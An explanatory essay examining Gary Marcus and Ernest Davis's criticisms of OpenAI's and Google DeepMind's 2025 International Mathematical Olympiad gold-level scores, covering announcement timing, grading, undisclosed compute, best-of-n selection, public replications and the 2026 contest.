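# Gary Marcus's caveats on the 2025 Math Olympiad gold-medal claims by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

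## What did the two companies announce, and what did Marcus say about it?

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. The IMO is a yearly contest for high-school students. Only human contestants receive medals, but 35 points was that year's cutoff for gold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who has long criticised AI companies' claims, called the results impressive. He objected that neither company had disclosed its methods or costs, that outsiders could not use the systems, that OpenAI had announced too early and hired its own graders, and that nobody had shown that the systems' ability was general. Marcus raised some of these points in posts on X and set them out more fully in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it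 all mean?* (2025), a Substack essay he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

### The contest and the gold cutoff

Each country sends up to six students. They work alone with pen and paper in two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. They hand in proofs, which are arguments that establish a result step by step, and experts mark each one from 0 to 7.

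Medals are awarded by rank, with gold going to roughly the top 8% in a typical year, so the cutoff moves with the difficulty of the problems. Contestants sat the papers in Australia on 15 and 16 July 2025, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). The IMO's *Results* lists 630 contestants from 110 countries, 72 gold medals, and cutoffs of 35 for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. Gold medalists made up 11.4% of the field, an unusually large share, because so many contestants tied on exactly 35.

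The tie arose because Problem 6 was far harder than the rest, and only six contestants solved it completely. Three of the six British contestants and both AI systems got full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth, for a total of 35.

### What OpenAI and DeepMind reported

OpenAI announced its result first, on 19 July, in posts on X by its researchers Alexander Wei and Noam Brown. Wei described the system as an experimental large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to predict text and can be trained further to reason through problems in writing. OpenAI was not releasing the model, and Wei did not expect it to release one with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

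*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) includes Wei's thread and many reactions to it. According to Wei, the model worked under the same rules as the contestants, with the official problem statements, two sessions of four and a half hours, and no tools or internet. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, solved problems 1 to 5 and produced no solution to problem 6. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, and OpenAI finalized the scores once all three agreed.

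Wei attributed the result to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Willison (2025), who recorded Brown's posts the same day, quoted a comparison between OpenAI's earlier o1 model, which "thought for seconds", and the new one, which thought for hours.

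Brown's larger claim was that the team had found new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. A program can check the answers on many mathematics tests because they are just numbers, but an IMO proof runs to pages and can take an expert hours to grade, which makes it hard to reward automatically. Brown also wrote that the model was not IMO-specific, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) pointed out that he did not share technical details. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, added that the model had received very little IMO-specific work. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reported that a three-person team took on the project a few months before the contest.

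DeepMind followed on 21 July. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* 35 points for an enhanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini model pursues several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. It too solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. The IMO's own coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students.

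Luong and Lockhart disclosed a little more than OpenAI had. The team used new reinforcement learning techniques with data on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving, gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The model produced proofs in natural language directly from the official problem statements, within the time limit. Unlike Wei, they did not explicitly say that the model was barred from using tools and the internet, though *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats it as confirmed that neither system had access to them. DeepMind promised a version of the model to selected testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers of Google's most expensive AI plan.

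DeepMind had set the previous mark in 2024, when its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems scored 28 of 42, one point below that year's gold cutoff. Those systems relied on formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, while informal proofs are written in the ordinary prose that mathematicians use with one another. Experts had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language by hand, and the computation took two to three days. The new score was seven points higher, the value of one problem, but the larger change was in the conditions. Willison thought the new DeepMind result "much more impressive" because a single model worked within the time limit and nobody had to translate the problems first.

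### Marcus's posts on X

Marcus's first questions were for OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* gives the most detailed account of them. He called the achievement impressive, then asked how the model's architecture differed from that of its predecessors, what each problem had cost, whether the training had used raw text or preprocessed data, and how far the results would transfer to other scientific fields. ZME Science quoted him calling it "genuinely impressive", with the same reservations about training, cost and generality. Mahavadi, writing for a smaller outlet in *OpenAI Achieves Breakthrough in AI Model, Wins Gold at Math Olympiad*, quoted Marcus as writing that OpenAI "has told us the result, but not how it was achieved".

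TBPN Digest's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind both hit IMO gold-medal math performance* (2025) attributes a harsher remark to Marcus, in which he calls it "almost cute" that an "insanely expensive" kind of LLM can match top high-school students on one task. The summary misspells names and gets other details wrong, so the wording is doubtful.

Marcus's most fully argued post, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, is about generality. He noted that OpenAI's model had scored only slightly better than DeepMind's system of the year before. People were excited, he thought, because they assumed the new model was far more general, and "we have not yet seen any direct evidence of that". This is a good point, because a gain of one problem would not have caused such excitement without OpenAI's claim to have used general-purpose techniques, and the public had only the word of OpenAI's staff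 for that claim. Tworek did say that the same reinforcement learning system was behind a second-place finish in a programming contest that week, which would be evidence of breadth, but the link between the two results also rested on OpenAI's word.

Marcus had recently argued that modern AI models were improving by relying on symbolic tools such as code interpreters. The Decoder observed that a model reasoning for hours in plain text, without such tools, would be at least partial evidence against that thesis.

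### The essay with Davis

Davis lists the essay in *Writings for a general audience* under his own name and then Marcus's, along with two earlier joint pieces from 2025 on AI and mathematics. The caveats attributed to Marcus are therefore partly Davis's work. Davis had placed sixth in the USA Math Olympiad as a high-school student and later finished in the top five of the Putnam, a university competition.

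Davis and Marcus began by calling a gold-medal score "awfully impressive" for an AI. The problems range from tough to "nightmarishly tough", they wrote, and successful scientists may keep an IMO gold on their CVs for life. They also compared the new systems with publicly available models. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics contests, had run several of these on the same six problems, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points, well short of bronze. Davis and Marcus accepted that progress since 2024 had been significant.

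Their medal figures contain errors that don't affect their argument. They correctly gave the number of golds as 72, but a few paragraphs later wrote of the "top 67" students in the world. The smaller number may come from early press reports, since Entrepreneur's *‘Astonishing’: AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold Medals* (2025) cited Reuters for 67 golds. They also put 26 contestants above 35 points and 45 on exactly 35, which adds up to 71, not 72.

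Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had written that the result "may end up looking like a 'moon‑landing moment' for AI". Davis and Marcus called this "simply preposterous" and mockingly redescribed the achievement as a 45-way tie for 27th place in a contest for high-school students. That ranking has little bearing on Bubeck's reason, which was that a machine for predicting the next word, with no tools, had written creative proofs for hard new problems. Davis and Marcus give a better reply later in the essay, where they doubt that the system was a standard LLM at all because OpenAI's proofs are written in an odd, muttering style.

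They faulted both companies for not publishing a technical description of their systems or explaining why the systems did so much better than earlier LLMs. Without an explanation, they argued, there was "little reason to take on faith" that the techniques would work on any other kind of problem, though outsiders also had no basis for predicting failure. Marcus had made the same complaint in 2023 about GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, architecture, energy use or training data. He called GPT-4 "a step backwards for science" in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished.

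By contrast, the essay comes close to commending DeepMind's conduct and reprimanding OpenAI's. DeepMind had coordinated with the IMO, accepted its grading, delayed the news at its request and announced a plan for release. OpenAI had communicated very little with the organisers, run the test itself, hired its own judges and published before the celebrations ended, with no clear plan to let anyone else try the model. Davis and Marcus saw a difference in culture between the companies. They contrasted DeepMind's record of work with scientists, above all the protein-structure program AlphaFold, with what they considered a thinner record at OpenAI. They were unfair to write that OpenAI had not stated that its system worked under the same conditions as the contestants, since Wei had said so on 19 July. However, OpenAI had not given a full account of how it ran the test.

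The essay closes with questions for both companies, in the hope that outsiders would one day examine the systems:

- How do the systems work, how did the companies train them, and did the gains in mathematics come at a cost on other problems?
- Do they generalise to other mathematics, to science or to wider classes of problem, or could they serve as a component in something that does?
- What did each problem cost, in computation and in expert help with training, and what would the economics be after release?
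- Can they work with computational tools and web search?
- What did they do with problem 6: give up, make partial progress, or invent a nonsensical answer?

OpenAI had already answered part of the last question. Wei had said in the announcement that the model produced no solution to problem 6, and he wrote elsewhere on X that it "knew" it did not have a correct one. The other questions remained unanswered. Just before publishing their essay, Davis and Marcus added a note about two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who had gotten the public Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems, with hints on two of them. Davis and Marcus called the researchers' openness about their method "delightful".

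### The caveats as claims

Four caveats come out of the posts and the essay, and evidence can bear on each of them.

The complaint about disclosure is that both companies withheld the method, training data, compute and cost, which readers need to interpret the score. The July 2025 announcements plainly lacked these details, but it is less clear whether that mattered. The secrecy concealed little of importance if outsiders could reach the same score cheaply with known models, and a lot if the score depended on enormous spending or on choosing the best of a great many attempts.

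Davis and Marcus also said that nobody would really know what the results meant until outside scientists could examine the systems. If the companies released the models, independent evaluators could test them on new problems and see whether they performed about as well or much worse.

The objection to early announcement and private grading applies only to OpenAI. Part of it is a matter of record: what the organisers asked for, whom they asked, and when OpenAI posted. The rest is about whether the graders OpenAI chose gave the marks that the IMO's coordinators would have given. OpenAI put the proofs online, so any mathematician could check them for errors.

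Marcus claimed that there was no direct evidence of generality. This was a claim about the evidence in July 2025, so later events cannot make it false, but they can show whether his doubt was justified. Success by the same models or methods in research mathematics, science or programming would count against the doubt, while successors that excelled at contests but remained ordinary elsewhere would support it. Marcus also makes some forecasts in the essay about AI and mathematical research, which later events could directly refute.

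## Was the result announced, graded and run fairly?

OpenAI didn't break an agreement when it announced its score on 19 July 2025, because it hadn't taken part in the talks where other AI companies agreed to wait. Many people at the IMO still thought the announcement was rude. OpenAI's grading was less independent than DeepMind's, though its proofs seem to have deserved their marks. No outsider confirmed how either company's model had produced its proofs.

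### The order of events

According to Mikhail Samin, who criticised OpenAI's conduct on X, the AI companies cooperating with the IMO met its representatives on 16 July, the second day of the exams, and agreed not to announce results before 28 July. A post by Harmonic, one of those companies, quoted in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, and a Reuters report in The Express Tribune both gave the same date. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. DeepMind announced on 21 July with the IMO's permission. Harmonic said it would wait until 28 July.

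Accounts differ on whether OpenAI announced its result before or after the ceremony. A message quoted in the online discussion *openai claims imo gold medal* placed the announcement before the ceremony, based on what a friend had told the writer. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company waited until the ceremony was over.

Brown was right. OpenAI posted after the ceremony, about ten minutes before the closing party was due to begin. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID number. *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started among users of the proof language Lean, includes a link to Alexander Wei's announcement, and the number in that link works out to 5:50 pm in Queensland. The programme had the ceremony starting at 4 pm and the party at 6 pm. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's graders also recalled that an AI company made its announcement within an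 hour of the students receiving their medals.

### Was OpenAI discourteous?

Joseph Myers, a contributor to Jiang's discussion, spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party. With her consent, he reported a general sense among the jury and the coordinators, the experts who mark the scripts, that it was "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony, not just until it ended, to keep attention on the students. Myers added that he was not speaking for the IMO or its board and had not discussed the matter with its president, Gregor Dolinar.

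Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, made a similar point without naming OpenAI. He wrote that DeepMind had not announced its result on the Friday because it respected the board's original request that "all AI labs" wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim.

Brown first replied that OpenAI had not been in touch with the IMO, except that he had told one organiser about the post beforehand. The organiser asked him to wait until the closing ceremony had ended, and OpenAI did. In a later post Brown described the organiser as a board member. He also said that about two months earlier the IMO had invited OpenAI to a formal version of the contest, in Lean, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on proofs in natural language. He said nobody had offered it a natural-language version. In a statement that Willison recorded,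 Brown also said nobody had asked OpenAI to hold the news any longer than it did.

These accounts are compatible. The companies that agreed on 28 July were the ones cooperating with the IMO, and OpenAI was not among them. Someone involved in the arrangements told Samin that OpenAI could probably have joined the 16 July meeting if it had contacted the IMO beforehand and shown interest. Brown therefore has a good answer to the accusation that OpenAI broke an embargo, but a weaker one to the accusation of discourtesy, since a company planning to publish a score on the IMO's problems could have asked the organisers what they wanted well before the last day.

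Davis and Marcus described OpenAI's dealings with the organisers accurately. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thought OpenAI's result was probably the more meaningful of the two, concluded that the company had broken no agreement but had failed to honour the competition properly. The practical difference between the companies was small, because DeepMind announced its result only two days later, well before the end of the week that the coordinators wanted companies to wait.

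### Who marked the proofs

In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (2025) describes how the IMO is marked, having served as a coordinator in both years. Before the exam, the organisers set a marking scheme for each problem that specifies how many points the usual kinds of partial progress earn. The leaders of each country's team then read their own students' scripts and agree on the marks with the coordinators. Coordinators also consult one another so that every student loses the same number of points for the same gap in a proof.

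OpenAI's three former medallists graded its proofs without the official marking schemes, which are not public. Myers did not think that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed the proofs either. On 28 June, more than two weeks before the exams, he had written in Jiang's discussion that a proper assessment of AI proofs required coordinators who had marked human work on the same problems, and that companies wanting one should have been talking to the organisers some time ago.

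The grading mattered because OpenAI's score was the minimum for gold. If a stricter grader had taken one mark off any of the five proofs, OpenAI's result would have been silver.

But a marking scheme is most useful for incomplete work, and OpenAI claimed no partial credit. Its graders had to decide only whether five proofs were complete, and outside readers could repeat that check on the published proofs. Davis and Marcus treated all five as correct, though they thought three of OpenAI's answers were significantly worse than DeepMind's. On problem 2, a hard geometry question, DeepMind's model gave a classical geometric argument, while OpenAI's converted the whole problem into more than 300 lines of algebra. Davis and Marcus said they were not arguing for deducting points over OpenAI's informal style.

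Other readers disagreed about how easy the proofs were to follow. One participant in Jiang's discussion could not understand them and thought the score would depend on how generous the grader was. Elsewhere, another reader went through OpenAI's solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5, found them wordy but valid, and expected them to get full marks. OpenAI's choice of its own graders was a procedural flaw, but it probably did not change the score.

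The IMO confirmed DeepMind's score. In a statement that Google published and SpaceDaily carried in an AFP report, Dolinar confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. But official grading of AI proofs was looser than the marking of students' proofs. One coordinator complained that company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. The coordinator wrote that this was nothing like normal coordination, which involves confidential marking schemes, team leaders and discussion among markers. The coordinator didn't name a company, so the complaint may or may not apply to DeepMind's scripts.

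### What the IMO did not check

Davis and Marcus also wrote that DeepMind's model "was run under the supervision of the IMO". Dolinar's other statement, issued on the day of the closing ceremony, makes this very doubtful. He warned that "the IMO cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used", and that it could not tell whether humans had been involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* cited the same warning. In their announcement that day, the organisers also described the companies as having tested their models "privately".

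Dolinar's two statements are consistent because the IMO could confirm that DeepMind's proofs were correct without knowing how the model had produced them. Davis and Marcus were therefore right that DeepMind's grading was more independent than OpenAI's, but the public had only each company's own account of how its model was run.

The IMO's lack of common rules for AI systems was the underlying problem. On 28 June, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, had predicted "possible chaos" for this reason. He had emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean translation of the problems and got no reply. Without an official translation, a company entering a formal system could write its own, or try several until it found one that let the system make progress. For systems that write ordinary prose, Buzzard wanted companies to submit one answer per problem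 for the IMO's coordinators to mark. He objected to a company producing 100 attempts and picking the best. He also complained that everything would happen behind closed doors and that nobody knew which companies would enter and then keep quiet about a poor score.

After the contest, a coordinator confirmed that no formal agreements or regulations had governed AI participation, so each company had in effect set its own exam rules. This clears OpenAI of the charge of breaking the rules, but it also makes "gold-medal score" less exact than it sounds for both companies.

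### Tao's altered exams

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, explained on Mastodon why such rules matter. The capability of an AI tool can vary by several orders of magnitude, he argued, depending on the resources and help it gets and on how its makers report the results. He asked readers to imagine an IMO with the same students, in which the team leader changes the format. The leader might:

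- give the students several days for each problem, or put them in an expensive time machine where months or years pass during the four and a half hours;
- rewrite the questions in a form that the students find easier;
- allow calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet;
- let all six students work together and share their progress and dead ends;
- suggest good approaches, and step in when a student spends too long on a bad one;
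- collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best;
- quietly withdraw the team if nobody finds a satisfactory solution.

The students still write every solution in these versions, but a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of the others. Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and human contestants, unless there is a controlled test whose method the competing teams did not choose themselves.

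The changes correspond to things that AI companies do. The time machine stands for computation, since a company can run many processors at once and fit far more work into the same few hours. DeepMind's 2024 systems had extra days and rewritten questions. Its 2025 model worked on solutions in parallel and received general hints, which resemble teamwork and coaching. Submitting only the best of many attempts is a common practice called "best-of-n", and Scientific American pointed out that students' scores would probably improve too if they could do it. The IMO's website also lists the marks of students who score zero, but a company doesn't have to disclose that its model failed.

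If Wei was accurate, the exam conditions in his thread rule out some of these changes for OpenAI, namely extra time, rewritten questions and outside tools. Davis and Marcus overlooked the thread, although Willison had copied it onto his blog on 19 July. Wei did not say there how much computation OpenAI used in the allotted hours, whether many copies of the model worked on each problem, or how OpenAI chose which proof to submit. Davis and Marcus would have been right to complain about those omissions alone.

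Davis and Marcus also misread Tao. He ended his post by declining to comment on any self-reported result whose methodology had not been public before the competition. They took this to mean that he was "refusing to acknowledge (or even name) OpenAI". But Tao added a note, marked as an edit, that his comments were "not specific to any single result of this nature". Davis and Marcus may have read the post before he added the note. Even without it, the post gave little reason to think he was snubbing one company. It did not mention OpenAI, and two of the altered competition formats it described, teamwork and hints, match things that DeepMind said it had done.

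Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections as valid but thought they changed the main conclusion little. He thought such details matter mostly when comparing models within a fairly narrow band of ability. He argued that 99.99% of high-school students would still almost always score zero if they had nearly all the advantages Tao described at once, excluding proof assistants, internet searches and hints that give away the first step. He also thought it was fair for a model to run many lines of thought in parallel, because AI systems can do that in real use too.

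This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that the models could do hard mathematics, because a group can't produce a correct proof if none of its members can write or recognise one. It is less useful on cost, which Davis and Marcus specifically asked about and Mowshowitz set aside. It also depends on the models having had no tools or internet access, and the only evidence for that was the companies' word.

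### The 2026 contest

The arrangements were tighter a year later in Shanghai, where students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, published by GMA News, that AI companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, said that the rules prohibited human intervention during testing and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading.

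These conditions address several of the complaints from 2025, above all private grading. As reported, they don't limit computation or the number of attempts, and they don't require a company to publish a bad score. The details come from AFP and Xiaohongshu rather than from the IMO, whose general regulations still restrict contestants to school students. By 2026 OpenAI had become a top-tier sponsor of the IMO Association and was giving gold medallists a year's subscription to ChatGPT Pro, as the IMO announced in *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*.

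Xiaohongshu and Huawei were the first to announce results, and both reported 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants matched that. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of a family of three. His article appeared on 22 July, two days after the contest closed, so the news again came sooner than the 2025 coordinators would have liked. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, informally tested four other models on the problems, outside the IMO's process. He reported that all four, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, got full marks.

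## How much did the undisclosed compute and unreleased models matter?

The missing details mattered more for the cost than for the method. Outsiders soon matched the score with a public model, so reaching it did not require a secret technique. But their success also showed how much a score depends on how people run a model, which neither company had fully described. A year later, anyone could use models at this level, some for a few dollars per exam.

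### What outsiders did not know

Davis and Marcus's complaint about secrecy has three parts. Outsiders didn't know how much the computing for each problem cost, didn't know how the systems worked, and couldn't run the test again. A company could fix any one of these without fixing the others. For instance, it could publish its computing costs but keep its training secret, or release a model without explaining how it was built.

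OpenAI had disclosed that its model reasoned for hours, and DeepMind that its model used parallel thinking, had extra reinforcement learning, and was given worked solutions and general hints. Neither company gave a cost, or the number of processors, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, which companies usually bill for) that would have let outsiders estimate one. Davis and Marcus called the cost of running the systems "clearly high", which was a reasonable guess, but they had no figure.

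### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 30% chance of solving each of five problems on any one attempt. With one attempt at each, its chance of solving all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If it instead makes four attempts at each problem and submits a correct proof whenever one of them is correct, it fails a problem only when all four attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. It therefore solves each problem about 76% of the time, and all five about 25% of the time. The same model is now about a hundred times as likely to score 35 points. With 32 attempts per problem, it would almost always solve all five.

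The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a perfect judge picks the winner. Real systems meet neither assumption, as Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) found when they built Nvidia's entry for the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, doubling one model's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised its score only from 135 to 139. When they instead spent about the same computation on 64 attempts by a differently trained version of the model, the score rose to 159. Attempts by a single model tend to fail on the same problems, so extra attempts help less than the calculation implies.

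Their judge was imperfect too. It accepted a proof only if all 16 separate checks approved it, but still passed one proof that a panel of other AI models scored at zero. At the contest, the system's own checks implied a total of about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30.

In Scientific American, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compared best-of-n to several students solving a problem separately and then meeting to choose which solution to hand in. This is a fair objection to calling such a score a gold medal. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a model can do the mathematics, unless a person chose the solution. Dolinar had warned that the IMO could not rule out human involvement.

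The uncertainty about attempts affects what was arguably the main achievement, the models' reliability. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Its author was impressed by the models' reliability, since each company's model had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs. But a model that gets a proof right on its first try is reliable in a different sense from one that writes hundreds of drafts and discards the bad ones, and readers needed to know which kind of reliability the results showed.

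### What public models could do

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) openly used best-of-n in *MathArena*, their test of public models. They had each model write 32 proofs for each problem, then choose one by judging its own proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament. They repeated the whole exam four times per model, and two human judges independently graded each winning proof without knowing which model had written it.

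Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points at about $108 per exam. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, later scored 16 points for $54, still short of bronze. xAI's Grok 4 cost the most, at $132, but scored 5, so higher spending did not guarantee a higher score. One judge looked at some of the raw proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10%, or about four points, without the tournament.

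Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, got much more out of the same model. They had noticed that Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one response, and that it almost always ran out before it had finished an IMO problem. They therefore built a scaffold, a program that prompts the model repeatedly, to spread the work over many responses:

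1. The model writes several initial solutions, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves each one, which gives it a second reasoning budget.
3. The same model, now under instructions to act as a grader, lists every critical error and every gap in the argument.
4. It reviews that list to remove false alarms, then revises the solution and sends it back for grading.
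5. The scaffold accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times.

The scaffold solved problems 1 to 5. For problem 3, it started from 20 initial solutions. On problem 2, Gemini's first try was nearly right, and the checking step caught the remaining calculation errors.

The first version of the paper included hints telling the model to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Davis and Marcus thought the hints made the result less clear-cut. Huang and Yang had already argued that both methods are standard, that a larger system would try them in some of its attempts anyway, and that the hints mainly saved computation. The later version supports their argument, because they removed the hints, used more computation, and still solved all five problems. They also got the same result with Grok 4 and GPT-5 in place of Gemini.

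Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had independently verified the original result and that Huang and Yang had not registered their plan beforehand. Huang and Yang also decided for themselves when a proof was good enough, much as OpenAI had chosen its own graders. But they published their prompts and proofs, and anyone with access to Gemini could repeat the experiment.

### What the replication did to Marcus's complaint

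The replication weakened the complaint about method. If a public model could reach 35 points with published prompts, the score did not require a secret breakthrough, and outsiders were missing less than Davis and Marcus had reason to fear. OpenAI's researchers had presented their result as evidence of new general techniques, but the score alone could no longer support that claim once an older model had matched it.

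Outsiders have since published ways to train for this kind of work. Moshkov and colleagues trained a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model by reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems. Another AI model graded the proofs, and the training largely followed a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is one way to reward the hard-to-verify work Brown described, but OpenAI may have used a different one.

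The replication, however, strengthened Marcus's complaint about cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 points in MathArena's test and 35 in Huang and Yang's, a difference of three problems that came entirely from how each team ran the model. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its score unless its makers also describe the scaffold and the computation.

Changing the scaffold also raised some scores on the 2026 problems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compared models in their makers' own coding agents with the same models in a scaffold called AutoFyn. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, passing that year's gold cutoff of 29. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gained nothing because it had full marks in both. The scaffold matters less as a model approaches a perfect score, but the public models of July 2025 were far from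 one.

Researchers' access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only partly addressed the complaint that nobody could rerun the test, because they couldn't experiment with either of the systems in the announcements. Epoch AI tried the public version of Google's Deep Think in early August 2025 and noted that it was not the version that had achieved the gold-medal score.

### Was cost only a passing objection?

TBPN Digest follows Marcus's "insanely expensive" remark with a reply, apparently from Will DePue of OpenAI: "Stop using expensive as a disqualifier." DePue predicted that the cost of a given capability would fall 100-fold a year. He guessed that a task that cost $3,000 in early test runs could cost $30 if a company tried to cut costs, though the $3,000 may not refer to IMO problems.

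Public models caught up quickly. In December 2025, MathArena submitted solutions to the Putnam, where the official jury graded them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, reports that DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, whose weights anyone can download, scored 86% with a scaffold, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. On the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO and is about as hard, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 98%. On the 2025 edition, the best model available beforehand had scored just under 5%. Open-weight models were still well behind on the 2026 contest, where DeepSeek's best scored 61%.

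By the 2026 IMO, open-weight models had also reached gold level. Nvidia's system scored 30 under official grading, and Nvidia released its weights, training data, code and submitted proofs. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported that the open-weight Kimi K3, in an open-source scaffold, solved formal versions of all six problems. This work did not rerun the July 2025 systems, but it gave outside scientists models of at least comparable ability to examine, which was most of what Davis and Marcus had wanted.

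Reported prices for the 2026 problems were low. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the company behind the coding tool Cline, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 for 12 cents. AI models graded the proofs. Cline ran each model several times, kept the best score on each problem after grading, and left the cost of the other attempts out of the price. This is best-of-n selection based on the grader's scores, as in the illustration above, so DeepSeek's score, one point over the gold cutoff, might well have been lower on a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is better supported, since Cline pointed to other groups that had also recorded a perfect score. Even so, the AutoFyn comparison implies that the model scored no more than 40 on average in OpenAI's own coding agent.

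In MathArena's 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $108 for 32 attempts at each problem, or a little over $3 for one attempt at the whole exam. Such an attempt might have earned four points. A year later, by a rough comparison, an attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same and could earn full marks.

Epoch AI estimates more broadly, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, DePue's $3,000 task would take nearly two years to reach $30, not one. But some prices have fallen faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a drop of at least 80-fold a year. DePue was too optimistic about the average rate but right that cost would soon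 stop being a good reason to dismiss the result.

Disclosure is still necessary even as prices fall. Nvidia's system matched DeepSeek V4 Flash's score of 30 in 2026, but it started with 384 attempts at each problem and used about 4,800 hours of processor time on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Assuming a price of $5 per chip-hour, the exam would have cost about $24,000, roughly 200,000 times Cline's 12 cents. The two scores also came from different graders and different rules for choosing a proof. Readers know about these differences only because both teams published the details. Nvidia's breakdown by problem shows that its system took about 12 chip-hours to find the proof it submitted for problem 1, but used more than 1,200 on problem 6 before the deadline and earned one point there.

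Cost also remains an open question for research problems, where models need more help. Scientific American described a scaffold for such problems that lets a ChatGPT model consult a "council" of other companies' models when it gets stuck. It did better than any single model, but the queries sometimes cost almost $1,000. Failed attempts add to the cost. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 included solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000. On average, the cost of each result therefore includes work on about eleven problems.

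## Did the scores show a general ability?

The scores alone did not show a general ability. The five problems the models solved were too easy to reveal a new ability, and in July 2025 outsiders had only OpenAI's word that its methods were general. Marcus was right about that. Within weeks, though, OpenAI reported strong programming results with the same model, and by late 2026 AI systems were helping to settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics. People still disagree about how far the ability extends to fields where answers are hard to check.

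### What "general" could mean

OpenAI might have found a general training method that would work in other subjects. Its model might already have been good at other things. Or skill at contest problems might carry over to research. Any one of these can be true without the others. DeepMind, for example, used the same AlphaZero method for chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate version for each game, and the chess version couldn't play Go.

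OpenAI's researchers claimed that both the method and the model were general, and in 2026 OpenAI still called the IMO system a "general-purpose reasoning model". Marcus doubted this because direct evidence was lacking.

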